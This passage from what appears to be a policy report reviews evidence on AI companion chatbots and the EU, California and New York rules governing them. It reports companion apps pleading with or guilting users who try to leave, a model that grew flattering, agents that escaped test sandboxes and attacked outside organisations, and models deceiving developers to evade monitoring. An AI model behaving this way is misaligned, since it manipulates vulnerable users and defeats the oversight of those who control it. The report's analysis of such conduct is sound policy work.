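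The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots designed as therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, notes that these chatbots have been tested in more randomised trials, which point to some short-term relief of symptoms. A regulator should not assume that a companion app has the same effect.

Whether a chatbot reduces loneliness depends partly on the alternative. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 new students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the diary. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than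 Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. The comparison with texting may not be relevant to someone who has nobody to text, though.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika, a commercial companion, with word games. Participants used one or the other for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which covers 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. This is some evidence that companions are not inherently addictive, but a trial this small could easily miss effects of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

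The evidence on use lasting longer than a month comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had remained heavily engaged with the chatbot had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of that link. This fits the theory that AI companions displace human contact. But the second survey measured engagement, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Almost two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

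### How many users show signs of distress

Millions of people now use AI for emotional support, mostly through general-purpose assistants. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly.

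OpenAI has published figures on the most serious cases. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), issued on 27 October, the company estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users in three categories:

- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

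ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The first share therefore corresponds to:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 560,000 people for psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

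The real numbers could be considerably different because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose 800,000 users discussed suicidal plans in a given week, and software detected 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.07% of everyone else, that would add about 560,000 people. The total would again be 1.2 million, but nearly half would be mistakes.

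Even a perfect count would not show what ChatGPT caused. Some people in the 0.15% were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT and may have turned to it because they had nobody else to tell. Others may have become worse during long conversations with it, and some may have felt better and sought help. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar people without it, or with a different version of it.

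### Notices, reminders and changes of design

People in the trials became attached even though they already knew what the required notices would have told them, that they were talking to AI. A label may still weaken the effect. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak titled *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. For a lonely user, this could mean less attachment but also less comfort. Disclosure may do more to counter false beliefs. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using warm versions of the AI for a month increased belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

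The laws require break reminders only every two or three hours, so participants in the trials would rarely have seen one. Nobody in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged even half an hour a day, and Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached in sessions of five to ten minutes. Reminders might help people who talk to chatbots for hours, whom the trials hardly studied. OpenAI added reminders during long sessions in 2025, but its October report gives no figures on whether users then took breaks.

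OpenAI reports that clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. This is useful evidence that a company can change how its model behaves. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and a better reply does not guarantee that the user is better off.

The trials give more direct support to rules about a chatbot's manner, such as the American limits on flattery and displays of affection towards children. Participants were randomly assigned to the warm or flattering version, so the differences in outcomes show what a less warm or less flattering design could achieve. Users also seem to lose little with such a design, since Kirk and colleagues' participants found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and came to like them more over the month.

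Attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and fell when the warmth became extreme. A rule that banned only the most extravagant declarations of love could therefore push companies towards moderate warmth, which produces more attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already close to that level. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than people who typed for the same length of time. That finding depends partly on how long people chose to talk, but it is a reason not to assume that a colder chatbot is always safer.

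The new laws in California and New York restrict chatbots' memory for children, but the evidence for restricting memory is weaker. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Those participants noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, but memory had little or no effect on most other outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues' AIs forgot everything after each conversation, and people still felt increasingly understood by them. Shi and colleagues want a legal cap on memory in emotional conversations because they think it speeds up attachment. They could be right about children, or about relationships that last for years, but the month-long trial in adults does not support them.

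The trials also bear on which products a law should cover. Shi and colleagues argue that people often stumble into emotional support while using an ordinary assistant, for example when a request for help with a tense email turns into a conversation about a colleague. Whether a chatbot plays a romantic role may also be a poor guide to its risk. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and found signs of disruption to daily life more often where the AI acted as a coach or guardian than as a soulmate. People who post in such forums are not typical users, and the researchers inferred these signs from the posts without diagnosing anyone.

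### Taking a companion away

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial experienced a mild version of what Chinese users went through in July 2026, when companies withdrew their AI companions. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44% accepted. People were twice as likely to accept after a month as after a single conversation. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

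These people had known their chatbot for four weeks and knew that the study would end. Someone who loses a companion of three years at short notice may well suffer more, but it would be hard to justify an experiment that deliberately caused such a loss. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to a product's closure among the traits that can make companions harmful, as a hypothesis for others to test. It also suggests that a companion's story could have a happy ending. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home, which was a gentler farewell for the child than the pet's death.

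### China's playtime limits for young gamers

From November 2019, China limited under-18s to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened next, using 7 billion hours of playing records from the 22 weeks around the change. The anonymised data came from Unity, an American company that makes software for building games, according to The Star's *Researchers question the effectiveness of China's game time restrictions for minors* (2023).

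Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of accounts that played this much rose from 0.77% before China limited playing time to 0.88% afterwards. This was a 1.14-fold increase, and they had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice, so they do not conclude that the rule backfired. Many other countries saw similar or larger increases over the same weeks. Average playing time also rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. In September 2021 China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and the records again showed no reduction.

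Children may have borrowed a relative's account, disguised their location or moved to games that ignored the rule. Zendle and colleagues checked for only one form of evasion and found no surge of new accounts. They also point to South Korea, where an analysis of players' own reports suggested that a night-time gaming ban for under-16s had not reduced playing time. South Korea repealed that ban in 2021.

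The Chinese result is limited evidence about children because the records cover all players, not only minors. Suppose minors held 10% of the accounts and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the rule had ended all heavy play by minors, the overall share would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.69%. The share rose by more than that, which could have hidden such a drop. A child who went from three hours a day to one and a half would not have affected the share, since neither amount counts as heavy. The data also contain 2.4 billion accounts, more than China's population, so many people must have had several. The study covers only games that use Unity's software.

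The study therefore cannot show that playtime limits fail to change children's behaviour, but it does show that a strict national limit produced no visible drop across a large part of the market. A government should not count a limit as a success merely because companies have installed it.

### What a regulator can infer

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a world with the AI companion to a world without it and to a world with a more responsibly designed one. The case for banning companions for children depends on the first comparison, while the case for a rule against flattery depends on the second. The largest trials mostly compare one chatbot with another, so they support rules about design better than they support bans. The main ones also studied adults, whereas the newest American laws protect minors. A legislature may still decide to protect children before the evidence is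 complete, but it cannot cite these trials as proof that a ban would help them.

A lack of measured harm in these trials does not prove that chatbots are safe. Suppose a chatbot caused one extra suicide a year for every 100,000 users. A month-long trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly record none, yet 800 million users would suffer 8,000 such deaths a year. Trials also tend to use milder products than people find in an app store. The experimental chatbots sold no subscriptions, while Rauh and colleagues found manipulative design in all five of the popular companion apps they examined, including features meant to increase spending and time in the app.

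Small average effects can still matter when a product has many users. If Kirk and colleagues' estimate held outside the trial, giving a million people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one would lead about 43,000 additional people to want it more while liking it less. Whether that justifies a law depends on how many of them go on to neglect their work, health or friends, which a four-week trial cannot show.

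Regulators could answer some of these questions by requiring large operators to test a new reminder or design change on a random half of users first and compare the two halves. OpenAI has enough users to detect effects too small to show up in a trial of 2,000 people, and it could follow those users for a year.

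## The European Union's AI Act, which uses both approaches

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both what chatbots do to their users and what the models behind them can do. Its product rules ban AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and they require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Its model rules require developers of the most capable models to look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. OpenAI has to follow both sets of rules because it trains models and runs ChatGPT, while a company that builds a small companion app on somebody else's model usually has to follow only the product rules.

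### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices. They are not binding, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive. A company breaks the ban only if four conditions hold at once:

1. It places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
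2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person then takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is easy to meet, since it covers free apps and apps from companies based outside the EU.

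For the second, subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit psychological weaknesses, and deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended any of this. One of the Commission's examples is a model that learns to manipulate because human feedback rewards it during training, which is close to how GPT-4o became more flattering in April 2025. But the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

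The third condition excludes ordinary persuasion and trivial effects. It can still cover people who know a chatbot is trying to influence them but cannot resist. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system affects, though they can consider one individual when the manipulation is highly personal.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Psychological harm can count even if it builds up slowly. However, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's largest fines.

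### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. An authority must also show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban is based on the assumption that these people already find it harder to protect themselves.

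Children get the most protection. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach where harm to them is uncertain but could be serious. Its examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture and a human-like system that simulates emotion and fosters an unhealthy attachment.

Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, because anyone can experience it. This leaves a large gap in the ban's coverage of companion apps, since lonely adults are among their most likely customers. To protect them, an authority would have to use the general ban on manipulation, which has an extra condition.

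### A companion that pleads with its user to stay

Some AI companions make it hard for users to leave. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion, and companions that said the idea hurt or frightened them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells in six companion apps and found that the chatbot answered about two in five with a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt.

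Suppose a 34-year-old woman says goodnight to her AI companion at 11 p.m., and it replies that it is frightened of being alone and begs her to stay a few more minutes. She usually stays until 2 a.m. After four months, she sleeps badly, rarely sees her friends and has lost her job.

The app meets the first condition if the company offers it in the EU. It probably meets the second too, since a program that claims to be frightened is giving its user false information to keep her there. The company could reply that she knew it was software and enjoyed the fear as fiction, or that the model had learned to plead from its training data, against the company's instructions. The second defence would fail if internal records showed that the company had measured how much longer people stayed after a plea and had kept the pleas for that reason.

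It is harder to establish whether the pleas distorted her behaviour. The company could compare users who received pleas with similar users who did not, but a regulator would have to obtain the data. Each decision to stay was also small, and the damage came from about a hundred of them. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue that the ban suits single decisions better than relationships, and that it sets no threshold at which influence becomes distortion. They also think the law's idea of manipulation depends too much on intent. The guidelines largely answer that objection, though the exception for incidental manipulation leaves part of the problem unresolved.

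Significant harm would probably be the hardest condition to prove. The company could say that the woman was already depressed, or that she stayed up because she was about to lose her job. Under the guidelines, a company is not responsible for outside events in a user's life that it could not reasonably foresee. A regulator only has to show that significant harm is reasonably likely, not that the app harmed this particular woman. But that requires evidence about users in general, and the company would certainly cite the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found almost no difference in emotional health between people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones.

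In the Commission's examples, whether the ban applies depends largely on harm. It could apply to a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. It would not apply to a companion app whose human-like, emotionally responsive design makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, even though the two apps could look almost identical at launch.

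If the user were 14, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) and would not have to show that the pleas impaired her judgement, but it would still have to show that significant harm occurred or was likely. China's rules prohibit the plea itself, so a single transcript could prove a violation.

European consumer law might also be easier to use. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's commercial decisions, and it doesn't require significant harm. The Commission's guidance on the directive counts a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so a consumer authority could challenge the pleas without proving that anybody became ill.

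### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. The Act does not require it to be repeated, whereas New York requires a notice every three hours. A company that advertises an "AI girlfriend" could argue that its product is obviously AI and needs no notice.

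Disclosure makes deception less likely, and the Commission treats it as a safeguard when it considers whether a chatbot breaks the ban on manipulation. It is not a complete defence, because some techniques may still distort people's behaviour even after they see a notice. Teo and colleagues add that a label works poorly if the chatbot behaves exactly like a person. They want companies to explain how they trained a companion chatbot and to describe its benefits and dangers.

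The Act has few rules for companion chatbots that fall between this notice and an outright ban. It has a middle category of "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks and keep detailed records, but it does not list companion chatbots there. A companion that inferred emotions from a user's voice might qualify as an emotion recognition system, but one that inferred them from typed messages would not, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. Under the Act, most companion apps therefore either break a ban that is hard to enforce or have to give their users little more than a one-sentence disclosure.

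### Models presumed to pose systemic risk

The rules for models start from capability. The Act presumes "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, in any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In deciding this, it may consider how many businesses and registered users the model has, but these numbers do not trigger any duty automatically.

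Systemic risk adds four duties to those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- evaluating the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at the level of the EU
- recording serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

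These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models released before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act states the duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

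Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework stating which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

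### Does the Code cover emotional dependence?

The Code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. One is harmful manipulation. The other three have little to do with companion chatbots: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The Code defines this as the risk that a model could be used to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It mentions persuasion, deception and personal targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot easily detect the influence. The main concern is damage to democracy and fundamental rights.

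The better reading of the Code is that it covers large-scale persuasion, and covers dependence only when someone uses it to persuade, for example by having millions of companions recommend the same candidate. Someone could argue that it covers dependence more broadly, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users reaches a large population, even if it talks to each of them alone, and influences them over many turns. But "strategic" suggests that somebody is pursuing an aim, such as winning an election or selling a fraudulent investment, and a companion that becomes the most important relationship in someone's life does not obviously serve such an aim.

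Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public health. Widespread dependence could qualify if it damaged enough people's mental health. But the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and dependence does not seem to be. The chatbot that made people more attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial ran on a model with 70 billion parameters. If its developer trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, like the smaller model in the same family, it used roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than two-thirds of the threshold.

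The duty to report incidents may be more useful. If a signatory's model contributed to a suicide, the AI Office should hear about it even if the developer had never treated dependence as a systemic risk. Several such reports could persuade the Office to ask for better tests. But the Office would receive no such reports about a companion built on a small model, however many people used it.

### Fines, dates and the 2026 simplification package

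| | In force since | Enforced mainly by | Maximum fine, as a sum or a share of worldwide yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025; fines since 2 August 2025 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% |
| Duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI | 2 August 2026 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |

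For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €1.4 billion for illegal manipulation and €600 million for neglecting a systemic risk. The Act's maximum fines are higher for harming users than for carelessly developing a dangerous model, although manipulation is harder to prove.

Under the product rules, fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower amount. A companion app with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €700,000 for manipulating its users and up to €300,000 for failing to disclose that it was AI.

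In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package came into force on 27 July. Its biggest change was to delay the obligations for many high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the Act's risk-based approach remains.

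The package also tightened the rules on products. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, as well as systems that create child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), these bans carry the same fines as the ban on manipulation. The ban on intimate images does not require proof of significant harm, as the manipulation ban does, so a regulator has to show only what the system produces and that the person did not consent. European lawmakers have not written a similarly direct rule for AI companions.

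The package also expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, Orrick reports. Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the Office would supervise AI systems whose provider had also made the underlying model. It would therefore supervise both ChatGPT and the model behind it, while national authorities would remain responsible for a companion app that used another company's model.

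### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's first known use of these powers concerns escaped AI agents rather than harm to users.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one of two such incidents in summer 2026. In the other, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security,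 external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation.

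Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and the companies had meant to keep their agents inside closed environments. On a literal reading, the exclusion would protect a developer testing an unreleased model, but not one testing a model it already sold in the EU.

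The Commission has a reasonable counter-argument that the Act applies before a model's release. The duty to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold can arise before training has finished, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. It would be odd to make a developer assess systemic risks from that point but ignore an attack the model carried out during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court rejected that view, the EU's rules on capability would miss some of the most serious incidents so far, which happened before release.

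### Italy's action against Replika

Before the AI Act existed, Italy restricted a companion app under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy.

Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age or block those who said they were children. The Garante was concerned about sexual replies to minors and about the app's influence on the moods of emotionally fragile people. It also thought Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for using children's data, since children generally cannot make a binding contract.

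That same month, Replika removed erotic role-play for users in general. It is unclear how much the Italian order contributed. Teo and colleagues say sudden changes like this left some users disoriented and distressed about what had happened to their "friends" and "lovers".

The Garante lifted its block in 2023 on condition that Luka made changes, but continued its investigation. On 10 April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, a decision it announced in May. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using personal data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age checks when the case began. It also found the checks Luka had since introduced deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind Replika.

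The case shows why regulators could act so early under privacy law. A companion needs intimate personal data to work, so a regulator can examine whether the company uses that data lawfully and doesn't have to prove that the chatbot harmed anyone. The Garante could stop the processing within days, although the fine took more than two years. But the violations concerned data and age checks, and a company could correct all of them and still offer a companion that begs adults not to leave. When Rauh and colleagues examined Replika after the fine, its sign-up process still included a long survey about users' desires and mental health. The app also gave each character a diary, adding to the impression that the character has a life while the user is away.

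### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act could address such designs directly. The Commission is developing it to update consumer law on addictive design, unfair personalisation, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and "dark patterns", interfaces that steer people into choices against their interests. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans dark patterns, but only on online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so the ban usually wouldn't cover a private conversation with a companion.

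The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled its formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. Reaching agreement took them eight months for the Digital Omnibus, which they treated as urgent, and about three years for the AI Act.

In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. It also asked the Commission to use the Digital Fairness Act against addictive design. The most useful provision for companions would ban specific tactics, such as making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, without requiring proof of significant harm.

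## California and New York laws for frontier developers

California and New York, the first American states to regulate companion chatbots, have also passed capability rules for the companies that train the most powerful models. Illinois has since enacted a law for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, is a narrower successor to SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut their models down, Mission Local reports. Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then convened a group of experts, whose *The California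 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this approach, companies design and disclose their own ways of managing risk, and government bodies check what they disclose. SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models, was signed by Newsom on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

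### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed the threshold, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties.

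The wording is less clear about a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model. If the compute used in the original training run counts towards the company's total, a few days of fine-tuning could make it a frontier developer.

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

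- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also does not cover the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

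### Disclosure without a licence

Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must follow the framework and review it every year.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

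Developers need no licence or approval to release a model, and SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If a company's framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model would break the law. But the company can amend the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop the promise, release the model and explain the change afterwards. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

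Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if it injures or kills someone. They must also report any harm on the catastrophic scale. The only incident they must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and then only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception. The public cannot obtain these reports, but the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

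SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger has to rely on an older California law, which protects employees who report legal violations.

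Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. The cap is low compared with the penalties in SB 1119, California's newest chatbot law, under which a company could owe $1 million for a negligent violation affecting 200 children.

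### Harms outside the definition of catastrophic risk

A chatbot that made millions of people lonelier would not pose a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, because loneliness is not death, serious injury or property damage. A court might count a severe psychiatric illness as a serious injury, but more than 50 people would have to suffer it in a single incident.

Even thousands of suicides a year caused by a chatbot could fall outside the definition, because they would probably count as separate incidents with one death each. The chatbot would not have helped to make a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and California treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime from murder. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without studying how its model affects users' mental health. California addresses those effects in SB 243 and the 2026 chatbot laws.

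### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

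The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to Mondaq, it also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if they had similar capabilities and their computing cost more than $5 million. The final law uses California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

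New York is stricter than California about deadlines and supervision. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) in The Machine Herald, a news site that uses AI to write its articles. The law firm Davis Polk notes that they must also file disclosures with the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, will write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the department can also enforce the law.

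California has no equivalent regulator. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine which companies the law covers, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York may therefore be able to demand more detailed disclosures without passing another law. Its penalties pose little threat to a large company. They are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

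### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, and most public accusations under it have come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In February, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

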